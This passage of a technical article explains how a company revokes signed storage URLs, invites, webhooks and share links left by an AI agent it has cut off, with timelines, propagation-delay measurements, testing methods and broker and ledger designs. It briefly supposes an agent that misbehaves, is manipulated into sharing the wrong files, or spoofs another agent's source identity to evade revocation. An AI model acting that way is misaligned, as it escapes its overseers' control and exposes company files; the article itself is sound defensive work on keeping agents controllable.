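| Azure user delegation SAS | The SAS's or the delegation key's expiry | 7 days from the key's start | Remove the issuer's roles | The issuer's other work |
| Azure service SAS with a stored access policy | The expiry set in the policy | No limit | Delete the policy | Other links that use the policy |
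| Azure account SAS, or service SAS without a policy | The SAS's expiry | No limit | Replace the account key that signed it | Every program and link that uses the key |
| Google URL signed with a downloaded or HMAC key | The URL's expiry | 7 days from its start date | Delete that key | Other programs and links that use the key |
| Google URL signed with a Google-managed key | The URL's expiry, or possibly key rotation | 7 days from its start date | Remove the service account's access to the bucket | The account's other work in that bucket |
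| Google upload form | The form's expiry | Apparently months | Same as for a Google URL | Same as for a Google URL |
| Google upload session | One week after it opens | Almost 14 days after someone signs the URL that opens it | Cancel the session at its own address | Nothing |
| Content-delivery link | The link's expiry | No limit | Remove the signing key | Every link signed with the key |
| Open document link | Nothing, unless someone set an expiry | No limit | Remove the open permission | Access for everyone else who uses the link |
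| Slack invite link | 30 days or 400 people | 30 days, unless an admin renews it | Deactivate the link | Access for invitees who haven't joined |
| Discord invite | 24 hours through the API or 7 days in the app, by default | No limit on Community Servers, 30 days on others | Delete the invite | Access for invitees who haven't joined |
| GitHub invitation | 7 days | 7 days | Cancel the invitation | Nothing |
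| Microsoft guest invitation | Nothing documented | No stated limit | Delete the guest account | Anything else shared with that guest |
| Membership gained through an invite | Usually nothing | No limit | Remove the member | That person's other work there |
| Incoming webhook address | Usually nothing | No limit | Delete the webhook | Other programs that post through it |
| Outgoing webhook subscription | Usually nothing | No limit | Delete the subscription | Any system that relies on the messages |
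| Webhook signing secret | Nothing | No limit | Replace the secret | Genuine messages, until both sides have the new one |

The administrator can also end a user delegation SAS by revoking the delegation keys, but this applies to every delegation key for the storage account, according to Cloud Guru's *Create a User Delegation SAS using Azure CLI*, a training exercise. Removing roles therefore affects fewer links if other people share files from the same account.

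### An incident on a clock

Suppose a company cuts off an agent at 09:40 on Monday 1 June. An administrator stops its process, revokes its sign-in tokens and prevents it from starting new role sessions. The agent leaves seven things behind:

| What the agent left | End if nobody does more | Next action | End after that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon download URL from a role session that ends at 10:00 | 10:00 today | 09:42: deny the session | Within a few minutes, at the latest 10:00 |
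| Amazon download URL signed at 09:00 with a user's long-term key, for seven days | 09:00 on 8 June | 09:44: deactivate the key | Probably within a few minutes |
| User delegation SAS that expires on Friday | 17:00 on 5 June | 09:46: remove the agent's Azure roles and revoke the delegation keys | Perhaps by 09:56, but Microsoft gives no maximum |
| Open link to an employee's document | No end date | 09:50: remove the open permission | Probably 09:50 |
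| Slack invite created at 09:20, which two people have used | Link: 1 July; memberships: no end date | 09:52: deactivate the link; 09:54: remove both people | Link: 09:52; memberships: 09:54 |
| Webhook subscription on a private GitHub repository | No end date | 09:56: delete the subscription | Probably 09:56 |
| Account-key SAS | 1 January 2036 | 10:00: replace both account keys | Soon after 10:00 |

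If the administrator did nothing after 09:40, the role-session URL, the user delegation SAS and the URL signed with the user's key, three of the seven, would stop working within a week. The invite link would expire on 1 July, but the two people who joined would still be members. The document link and the subscription would keep working until someone found and removed them.

Denying the role session saves at most 18 minutes. It's worth doing here because the rule affects only the agent's session. If the only option were to end every session of a role that runs the company's website, waiting until 10:00 might be better.

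The administrator replaces the account keys last because this has the widest effects. The company needs time to prepare its other programs for the new keys. The administrator also removed the agent's permission to fetch keys at 09:46, but that change may take ten minutes to apply everywhere. In the meantime, the administrator closes the recorded links. According to Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* reference, each call replaces only one key, so replacing both takes two calls. If the account holds very sensitive files, the administrator should replace both keys immediately and again after the delay.

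By 09:58, everything except the account-key SAS should have ended or be about to end. Any other program that used the user's Amazon key needs a new key, and colleagues have to reissue their own user delegation links for the storage account. After 10:00, programs that use the account keys will fail until someone gives them the new keys.

### Propagation delays

The times in the last column of that table are estimates because changes take time to spread. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns of this delay in Identity and Access Management (IAM), Amazon's permission system, and advises customers to check that a change has spread before relying on it.

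Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* estimates the delay before several kinds of access change take effect. Microsoft's technical reference gives no figure for Azure Storage, but a Microsoft employee gave one for roles in an answer on the company's forum (Sumarigo-MSFT, 2024). Joe Leon (2026), a researcher at the security company Aikido, measured the delay for Google credentials in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*.

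| Change | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon policy | "A few minutes" | AWS |
| Azure role assignment | Up to 10 minutes | Sumarigo-MSFT |
| Azure delegation key | No figure | Microsoft |
| Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Google group membership | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Google Cloud |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
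| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes | Leon |
| Google Drive external-sharing setting | Up to 24 hours | Google |

On Google Cloud, how long it takes to remove access depends on the method. Removing an account from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding it, and changes to nested groups are slower still. If an agent gets its access through a group, an administrator can probably end that access sooner by adding a deny policy than by removing the agent from the group.

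An issuer that is still active during any of these delays can undo an incomplete revocation.

#### Aikido's measurements

Leon found the longest delays with Google API keys, strings that identify a customer's project to services such as Google Maps and the Gemini AI models. These keys don't sign storage URLs, but an agent may leave one in its logs, and the study shows how unevenly a revocation can spread.

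Leon ran ten trials over two days. In each, he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another.

Leon then ran five trials from virtual machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and south-east Asia, sending requests from all three at once. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was about 49 per cent from the first two regions and 22 per cent from Asia. Working from outside Google, he couldn't explain the difference. He noted that a higher request rate might have found servers that accepted the key for longer.

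The figure of about five seconds for service-account keys is more relevant to signed URLs, because an agent can sign URLs with those keys. It suggests that deleting such a key works quickly. But Leon doesn't give the number of trials or report testing a signed URL, so the result doesn't establish the longest a storage link could keep working after the key is deleted. New-format Gemini keys took about a minute.

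Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", treating the delay as a known property of the system. Aikido published the findings on 21 May 2026, according to the news site PPC Land (2026). The next day, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its highest priority. It doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. Leon advises anyone who deletes a leaked API key to assume it will work for another 30 minutes. That seems sensible until Google publishes a shorter limit or someone repeats the measurements.

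### Testing the links

A tester should request each known link from outside the company's network, using a program or private browser window with no saved login. If possible, the tester should also do this once before the revocation, because a link that worked at 09:41 and fails at 10:10 is better evidence than one first tried at 10:10.

The test also needs a control, such as a new link to a harmless file, signed with a different credential that still works. If the control fails too, the fault may be in the test. For example, AWS notes that some corporate proxies change requests in ways that make a valid signature fail.

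Testing an upload link replaces the file if the link still works, so the tester should save a copy of the current file and upload that copy. Opening the link in a browser isn't a valid test, because the browser sends a download request, which the signature doesn't cover.

#### Reading the error

The error shows why a request failed and whether the link could work again. On S3, an expired URL and a denied one can both return the code AccessDenied, but with different messages. The example reply in AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the error "Request has expired"* includes the message, the URL's expiry and the server's time, so the tester can see that the URL had expired almost 13 hours earlier. AWS's *Error responses* lists the other S3 codes below.

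| Reply | Likely meaning | Could the link work again? |
|---|---|---|
| S3: AccessDenied, "Request has expired" | The URL has expired | No |
| S3: ExpiredToken | The temporary credential has expired | No |
| S3: InvalidAccessKeyId | S3 doesn't recognise the signing key | Not if someone deleted the key |
| S3: AccessDenied, without the expiry message | The signer lacks permission | Yes, if someone restores it |
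| S3: NoSuchKey | No file has that name | Yes, if someone uploads one |
| S3: SignatureDoesNotMatch | The request differs from the one the agent signed | Unknown: repeat the test with an exact copy |
| Azure: "Signature not valid in the specified time frame" | The SAS has expired or hasn't started | Yes, if its start time is in the future |
| Azure: AuthorizationPermissionMismatch | The SAS or its issuer lacks permission | Yes, if someone restores the issuer's roles |

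If a presigned URL returns NoSuchKey, S3 has probably accepted the signature before reporting that the file is missing, so other links signed with the same credential may still work. The "key" in the error is the file's name, not a signing key.

Azure's error about the time frame can be misleading because it also appears when a link is not yet valid. In a 2013 case, Microsoft traced it to a SAS whose start time was two seconds ahead of the server's clock. A tester who sees this error should check both the start and expiry times in the link.

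Azure's AuthorizationPermissionMismatch error doesn't identify the missing permission. Pike (2021), in *URL(Sas) for blob access generates 403 error on Azure*, got it from a user delegation SAS that had worked during development, even though he had assigned three storage roles. An administrator who removes an agent's roles should expect this error but still check the role assignments, because the error can also appear while roles are assigned.

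In the incident above, the role-session URL should return AccessDenied at 09:50 because of the deny rule, and ExpiredToken after 10:00. The later result is stronger because a colleague could remove the rule, but nobody can extend an expired session.

Recorded links don't all return the same errors when they stop working, so the test depends on the type of link. For a document link, the tester should open it and check that the document doesn't appear, because a service may report success even when it shows only a login page. For an invite, the tester should open the page without joining and check the member list. For an outgoing subscription, the tester can confirm that the entry is gone and ask the recipient whether messages have stopped, but the company can't check the recipient's server itself.

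#### Repeating the test

A refusal may come from one server that has received the change while others still accept the link. If a proportion *s* of requests still succeeds and each result is independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row all fail is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

In Leon's trial where 5 per cent of requests still succeeded after one minute, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of ten test requests all failing. It would take 59 requests to reduce that chance below 5 per cent, and even 59 may not be enough, because requests from one machine may keep reaching the same servers. Waiting until the expected delay has passed and testing again, ideally from another region too, is more useful than sending many requests at once.

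For the incident above, the tester could try every link at 10:10 and again at 10:30. If the provider gives no maximum delay, testing again the next day takes little effort. If a link works in any of these tests, the administrator has to look for the cause, such as a second role that still grants access.

#### Links that nobody found

A tester can check undiscovered links indirectly by testing the credential behind them. If the administrator deactivates a user's Amazon key and a known URL signed with that key then returns InvalidAccessKeyId, other URLs signed with it should fail too. If no such URL is known, the administrator can sign one for a harmless file before deactivating the key, then test it afterwards.

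This reasoning works only if the revocation covers the whole credential. If a rule denies access to one file, links to other files may still work. On Azure, links signed with the second account key may still work even if a link signed with the first key fails.

#### Watching the logs

Logs show whether anyone else is still trying the links. A failed request after the cut-off suggests that someone has a copy of a link, and a successful one means that some access remains. The administrator should check when each request was made, because a log that arrives at noon may record a download from 09:30.

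Google's console groups requests made with any deleted API key under apikey:UNKNOWN, so an administrator can't tell whether they came from the agent's key or from an old program that still uses another deleted key. Requests that succeed before the deletion takes effect still appear under the key itself.

A log with no requests shows only that nobody used the links during that period, so logging should continue until every credential has passed its maximum lifetime, even if every test attempt to use the links has failed.

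### False assurances

Several results can make a link seem dead when it isn't:

- **The new setting appears in the console.** AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* explains that IAM shows a change immediately, but the system that enforces it can lag by several seconds or longer. Google likewise removes a deleted API key from view while some servers still accept it.
- **The file has gone from storage.** A content delivery network may still serve a cached copy.
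- **The browser shows an old error.** It may have cached the page from an earlier test. A cached copy of the file can cause the opposite mistake, making a dead link seem to work.
- **A signed-in colleague can't open the link.** The service may be checking that colleague's account, while someone who isn't signed in can still get through.
- **The link fails from the tester's network.** An Azure SAS limited to the supplier's network addresses fails for the tester but still works for the supplier.

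## Issuing links that end with the agent

An owner can avoid much of this clean-up by deciding, before an agent starts work, whose credentials its links will use and how long those links can last.

### Share with a named recipient

If the supplier has an account that the company's service recognises, the agent can share the drawings with that account instead of sending an open link. On Amazon, the bucket's owner can let the supplier's role read one folder. Microsoft prefers this approach on Azure, where despindola (2026), in *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*, advises owners to give people access through Entra ID and use a SAS only if they need one.

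Access granted to named people can still outlast the agent, but a stranger can't get in with the link alone, and the owner can remove one recipient without affecting the rest. A user-bound shared access signature (SAS) gives a signed link similar protection.

This is inconvenient for the recipient. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), a paper on web credentials, describes the frustration of clicking a shared link and landing on a page that asks for a new account. Someone at the company also has to remove the access later. For a small supplier who needs one file once, a bearer link may be the only practical choice.

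### Sign with a credential made for one task

If ten programs share a role, ending that role's sessions to stop one agent's links disrupts the other nine. A separate session for each task avoids this. On Amazon, the setup has four steps:

1. An administrator creates a role that can read only the files the task may share, such as those under drawings/supplier-42/.
2. A launcher program, which the agent doesn't control, assumes the role and sets the source identity to agent7-task184.
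3. The launcher gives the agent that session's temporary credentials and no others.
4. To end the task's links, an administrator adds a rule that denies everything to that source identity.

A wildcard rule for agent7-* ends the links from all of agent 7's tasks. The company should never reuse a task's name, because the old rule would block the new task.

The launcher matters because Amazon doesn't control what value a caller supplies as the source identity, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. An agent that started its own sessions could choose another agent's name. A role's trust policy must also permit callers to set a source identity, or the attempt to assume the role fails. When a company starts using source identities, existing programs that move from one role to another may therefore break until it updates each role's trust policy.

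The narrow role also limits what a confused or manipulated agent can share. Advanced Web's *Limit permissions with roles for signed URLs* gives the example of a server with two functions, each signing links for a different bucket. If both use the server's general credentials, only checks in the code prevent a user from tricking one function into signing a link for the other's bucket. Giving each function its own role means Amazon refuses such a link even if those checks fail.

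The main nuisance is that links signed late in a session expire when it ends, which may be sooner than intended. For 15-minute links, Advanced Web recommends setting the software to refresh its credentials when less than 15 minutes remain. The launcher has to set the same source identity on each new session so that one rule still covers all the sessions.

On Google Cloud, the equivalent is to give each agent its own service account and have it sign only as that account. Disabling the account should then end that agent's links and no others. On Azure, if each agent has its own identity, an administrator can end its user delegation links by removing that identity's roles. A separate identity for each task would make revocation more precise on both services, but the company would soon have hundreds to create, track and delete.

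### Cap lifetimes on the server

An agent can request a seven-day link even if its instructions specify ten minutes, but a limit set on the server applies whatever the agent requests.

#### Amazon's signature age

S3 has a policy condition, s3:signatureAge, that compares the time of a request with the date in the signature. The value is in milliseconds, so ten minutes is

10 × 60 × 1,000 = 600,000.

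Suppose a bucket denies presigned requests with a signature age above 600,000. At 14:00, an agent whose session ends at 17:00 signs four links, each with a stated life of seven days:

| Date in the signature | When the link works |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | 14:00 to 14:10 |
| 16:00 | 16:00 to 16:10 |
| 16:55 | 16:55 to 17:00 |
| 18:00 | Never, because the session has ended |

The condition limits each link to ten minutes but doesn't control when those ten minutes begin. Eighteen links dated ten minutes apart would cover the whole three hours. Only the end of the session stops this, so the condition is effective only with temporary credentials.

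The cap doesn't block the older Version 2 signatures, because AWS sets their signature age to zero. The owner therefore needs a second rule that denies Version 2.

S3 checks the condition when someone uses a link, so adding the cap also disables links that agents issued earlier, once their signatures are more than ten minutes old.

An administrator can attach the rule to one bucket, to many buckets at once, or to the organisation's users and roles. The bucket version covers the most, because it also applies to Amazon's own services and signers from outside the organisation. AWS suggests exempting a program that needs longer links by giving its role a tag such as long-presigned-allowed. The agent must not be able to add that tag to its own role.

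A short cap can break other work. Employees can share files from the S3 console with links that last up to 12 hours, but a ten-minute cap would make those links fail after ten minutes. AWS reports that Redshift Spectrum queries work with a cap of 16 minutes but become unreliable with very low values. With a cap below 60 seconds, small clock differences can cause S3 to reject valid requests.

#### Network restrictions

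The owner can also require requests to come from particular network addresses. AWS documents two places to set this rule. If it's on the agent's role, it applies to the agent and to everyone who uses the role's links. If it's on the bucket, it applies to every request for the bucket's files.

Restricting a link to the supplier's network makes it useless to most people who find it if it leaks to the public web. The restriction doesn't stop someone else on that network, and it blocks the supplier's staff when they work from home. It suits transfers between two companies' servers better than links for people.

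#### Azure's expiry policy

Azure's SAS expiration policy is weaker than its name suggests. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* presents the policy as a way to "recommend or enforce" a maximum life, but the effects it describes for an overlong SAS are a warning to its creator and, if the owner has turned on logging, an entry in the storage logs when someone uses it. An agent that signs on its own machine may never see the warning. Before relying on the policy, an owner should create an overlong link and test whether Azure refuses it.

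The policy measures the time between a link's start and expiry, so a one-hour link that starts next month probably complies. It doesn't apply to user delegation keys, which can still last seven days. A limit below three days stops Azure File Sync, which copies files between Azure and a company's own servers, from renewing its access. On some older storage accounts, the owner has to replace both account keys before turning the policy on.

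#### Share links

For document links, the most useful cap is a default expiry date. If agents create five open links a week, 260 accumulate in a year without an expiry. With a four-week expiry, no more than about 20 work at any time. If the document service can't set a default, the tool that the agent calls can add an expiry to each link.

The company can also withhold the tool for creating open links, or turn off external sharing for the agent's account where the service allows it. An agent that needs an open link then has to ask a person, which takes longer but means someone knows why the link exists.

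### Put a broker in between

With a broker, the agent gives each recipient a separate address on a server the company controls, and the server creates a short-lived signed link each time someone uses the address. The company can cancel one recipient's address without changing the credentials or the file.

The idea predates the web. In the doctoral thesis *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) considered a program A that gives program B a capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and permits its use. If A simply copies the token to B, B can copy it to others, and A can't take it back.

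A can instead create a small program, which Redell called a caretaker, that keeps the token and uses it on B's behalf. A ends B's access by taking the token away from the caretaker. But each use requires an extra call, and a caretaker that serves several recipients has to rebuild much of the system's access control. Redell therefore considered using one caretaker for each grant that A might want to revoke separately, and then an option with less overhead, a tiny piece of memory called a link segment that holds the token. B receives a pointer to the segment, and A revokes access by destroying the segment. If B passes access on through its own segment, B can revoke that part too.

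Redell warned against reusing a storage slot for a different token, because an old pointer would then reach the new object. Almost 50 years later, Sivakumaran found much the same fault in Azure's links. A broker should never assign an old address to a new file.

#### The request flow

1. The agent asks the broker to share a file. The broker checks that the agent may share it, records the grant in a ledger and returns an address containing a long random string.
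2. The recipient opens the address.
3. The broker finds the ledger entry and checks that it is active, has not expired and permits the operation.
4. The broker signs a storage link that lasts 60 seconds and redirects the recipient to it.
5. The storage service checks the signature and sends the file directly.

If the company cancels the entry at 09:40:00, someone who received a signed link one second earlier can still start a download until 09:40:59.

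The developer who built a Lambda function to sign new S3 links on demand had most of this design but lacked the ledger, so nobody could cancel one address before it expired without affecting the others.

#### The ledger entry

*AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, gives a useful starting list of fields. Its tokens record the agent, action, resource, declared purpose, session, expiry and number of permitted calls. A gateway checks expiry, revocation and the remaining calls before each action. A ledger for links needs some further fields:

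| Field | Example | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A hash of the random string | To match requests without storing a working link |
| Issuer | Role session agent7-task184 | To find everything from one task |
| Responsible person | Maria | To decide whether the link should continue |
| File | Path and version | To avoid serving a later file with the same name |
| Operation | Read | To refuse uploads |
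| Recipient and purpose | Supplier 42, bridge drawings | To judge whether the link is legitimate |
| Expiry | 17:00 on Friday | To limit a forgotten grant |
| If the agent ends | End, or continue under Maria | To settle the question in advance |
| Status and uses | Active, one download | To cancel the link and trace its use |

The same ledger can cover invites, webhooks and document links if the broker creates them and saves the ID the service returns for each. A clean-up program can then delete them by ID if its account has permission.

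#### What it costs

The redirect adds one request before each download. The delay won't be noticeable on a large file, but it could slow a page with hundreds of small images.

The broker also adds a point of failure. Suppose the storage service is available 99.99 per cent of the time and the broker 99.9 per cent. If their faults are independent, downloads work

0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.89%

of the time. Over 30 days, expected downtime rises from about 4 minutes to about 48.

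A broker that redirects downloads needs little bandwidth because it handles only short messages. A broker that passes the file through itself has to receive and send every byte, so ten downloads of a 200 GB file put 2,000 GB through it in each direction. But it can stop a download in progress, which a broker that redirects can't.

The broker also needs access to every file that agents share, which makes it an attractive target. It can reduce the risk by signing each link with a role limited to the relevant folder. Unless the broker asks recipients to sign in, its addresses are still bearer capabilities.

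### Macaroons

A macaroon is a bearer credential whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. Birgisson and colleagues build it from a chain of keyed hashes. For a store of numbered data blocks, the chain might be

*s*₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "blocks 100 to 500")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only").

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last hash. Someone who holds *s*₁ can compute *s*₂, but can't work backwards to *s*₀ and drop the first restriction. The service has the root key, so it can recompute the chain and check each restriction against the request.

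A supplier could therefore give a subcontractor a narrower credential, valid only for one drawing and only until Friday, without contacting the company. A presigned URL doesn't allow this, because adding a restriction would invalidate its signature.

A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the company could require proof, valid for one minute, that nobody has revoked the agent's task, and stop issuing proofs when it wants to end the links. Birgisson and colleagues measured 16 microseconds to create a macaroon in Python and 96 to verify one, but requesting the proof takes much longer. If the proof service fails, the links stop working, as they do when a broker fails.

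*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, accepts macaroons for simple cases where all the services that check them trust one another. They are a poor fit elsewhere because every service that checks a macaroon needs the root key and could use it to forge new ones. Biscuits, a similar token that *CAPMAS* (2026) describes, avoid this by using public-key signatures. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard and that the library most people treat as the standard is quirky.

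*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tokens based on macaroons or Biscuits for passing authority between agents. But Amazon, Azure and Google use their own formats for signed storage links, so a company would still need a broker to check the token and sign an ordinary link. The extra work seems worthwhile only if recipients often need to pass narrower access to others; otherwise, a ledger is simpler.

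### A download two days later

Suppose an agent finishes at 15:00 on Monday and the supplier can't start downloading a 200 GB set of drawings until 15:00 on Wednesday. At 100 megabits per second, the download takes about four and a half hours.

| Choice | Can the supplier start on Wednesday? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own account | Yes | Someone has to set up the access and remove it |
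| Amazon URL from the task's role session | No, because the session lasts at most 12 hours | The company has to issue another link |
| Amazon URL from a user's permanent key | Yes, unless a signature-age cap blocks it | The agent holds a key that never expires |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Yes, if the delegation key is still valid and the agent's identity keeps its roles | The company can't remove those roles on Monday |
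| Google URL signed with a Google-managed key | Perhaps, because Google guarantees the key for only 12 hours | The link may fail without warning |
| Broker address | Yes | The broker has to be running |

Even Amazon's longest temporary credentials, at 36 hours, would expire before Wednesday afternoon. The signed links that can last until then depend on a permanent key, on permissions the agent no longer needs, or on Google not rotating its signing key before then.

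The broker handles this case best, but it makes interrupted downloads harder to resume. If the connection drops at 17:00, the 60-second storage link will have long expired, and AWS will refuse to resume the download with it. The supplier's software has to return to the broker's address, get a new link and request the rest of the file. Some download programs may retry the expired link instead, so the company should test this first. The broker could sign a five-hour link for this recipient, but if someone cancelled the grant at 15:10, the link would still work for almost five more hours.

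### Should the links end with the agent?

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that when someone ends a software proxy's authority over an account, the revocation should invalidate its active credentials and stop pending automated work. In *AgentCap*, a delegated token can't expire later than the token it came from. If links followed the same rule, they couldn't outlast the agent's authority. This makes sense after an agent has misbehaved, because the agent chose which files to share and who received them. If a legitimate link stops working as a result, the company can reissue it in minutes, whereas it can't recover a file that the wrong person has downloaded.

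The Wednesday download shows why the rule shouldn't apply everywhere. The company wanted the supplier to have the drawings, and the agent stopped only because it had finished. According to *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, a general property of capabilities is that they can outlive the process that created them. A strict rule could also make security worse, because engineers who need a two-day link might keep the agent's credentials alive for two days or give the agent a permanent key.

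Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, offer evidence that ending everything downstream of an agent cuts off too much. They treat delegations as a graph *G*, in which reach(*G*) is the set of agents with at least one unbroken chain of authority from a trusted source. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should then affect only

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

the agents that have no other chain.

They tested 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and ran each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, an agent received authority from more than one source. Revoking everything below a withdrawn delegation would have wrongly cut off shared agents in 320 cases. They also describe the opposite error, where revocation stops at an organisation's boundary and misses an agent on the other side. The study covers agents, not links, and 25 combinations don't show how common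 shared authority is in practice. But the same principle applies to links. If Maria independently approved the supplier's link, stopping the agent doesn't remove the reason for it.

Liu and colleagues point out that multiple withdrawals of authority need care. Suppose Maria and the agent each have authority to keep a link open, and the company withdraws both on the same day. The system has to consider the two withdrawals together, because if it considers each one separately, it will find the other authority intact both times and keep the link.

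*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that work may continue after a revocation only if the system first reassigns it to another authority that is sufficient on its own. For the supplier's link, the ledger would have to name Maria as the authority, and Maria would need her own permission to share the drawings. Keeping the link without this change would leave the agent's revoked authority in effect.

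Their tests also support checking at the point of use. In a simulation without real cloud providers, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that only retired the agent's authority. The receiving service rejected the action in both runs where it also had its own block. A broker provides that kind of block for links.

Some links should still end automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design in which credentials expire soon after their parent stops proving that it is still running. That would suit a link that another program needs only during the task, but it would end the supplier's link on Monday. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates a person's long-lived authorization from the short-lived authority for each run. A company could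 attach the supplier's link to the person's authorization and temporary working links to the run's authority.

It seems better for links to end with the agent unless a named person takes responsibility for them. When the agent finishes routinely, Maria can take over the links that recipients still need. But if the company revokes the agent for misbehaving, the broker should suspend all the agent's links, including those Maria took over, because she may have relied on the agent to tell her who the recipients were.

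Suppose the company discovers a fault on Tuesday morning, when the agent has 40 active broker addresses. The broker suspends all 40. Maria confirms the supplier's identity and the list of drawings, then restores the supplier's address before Wednesday. Each of the other 39 stays closed unless someone can explain why its recipient needs it.
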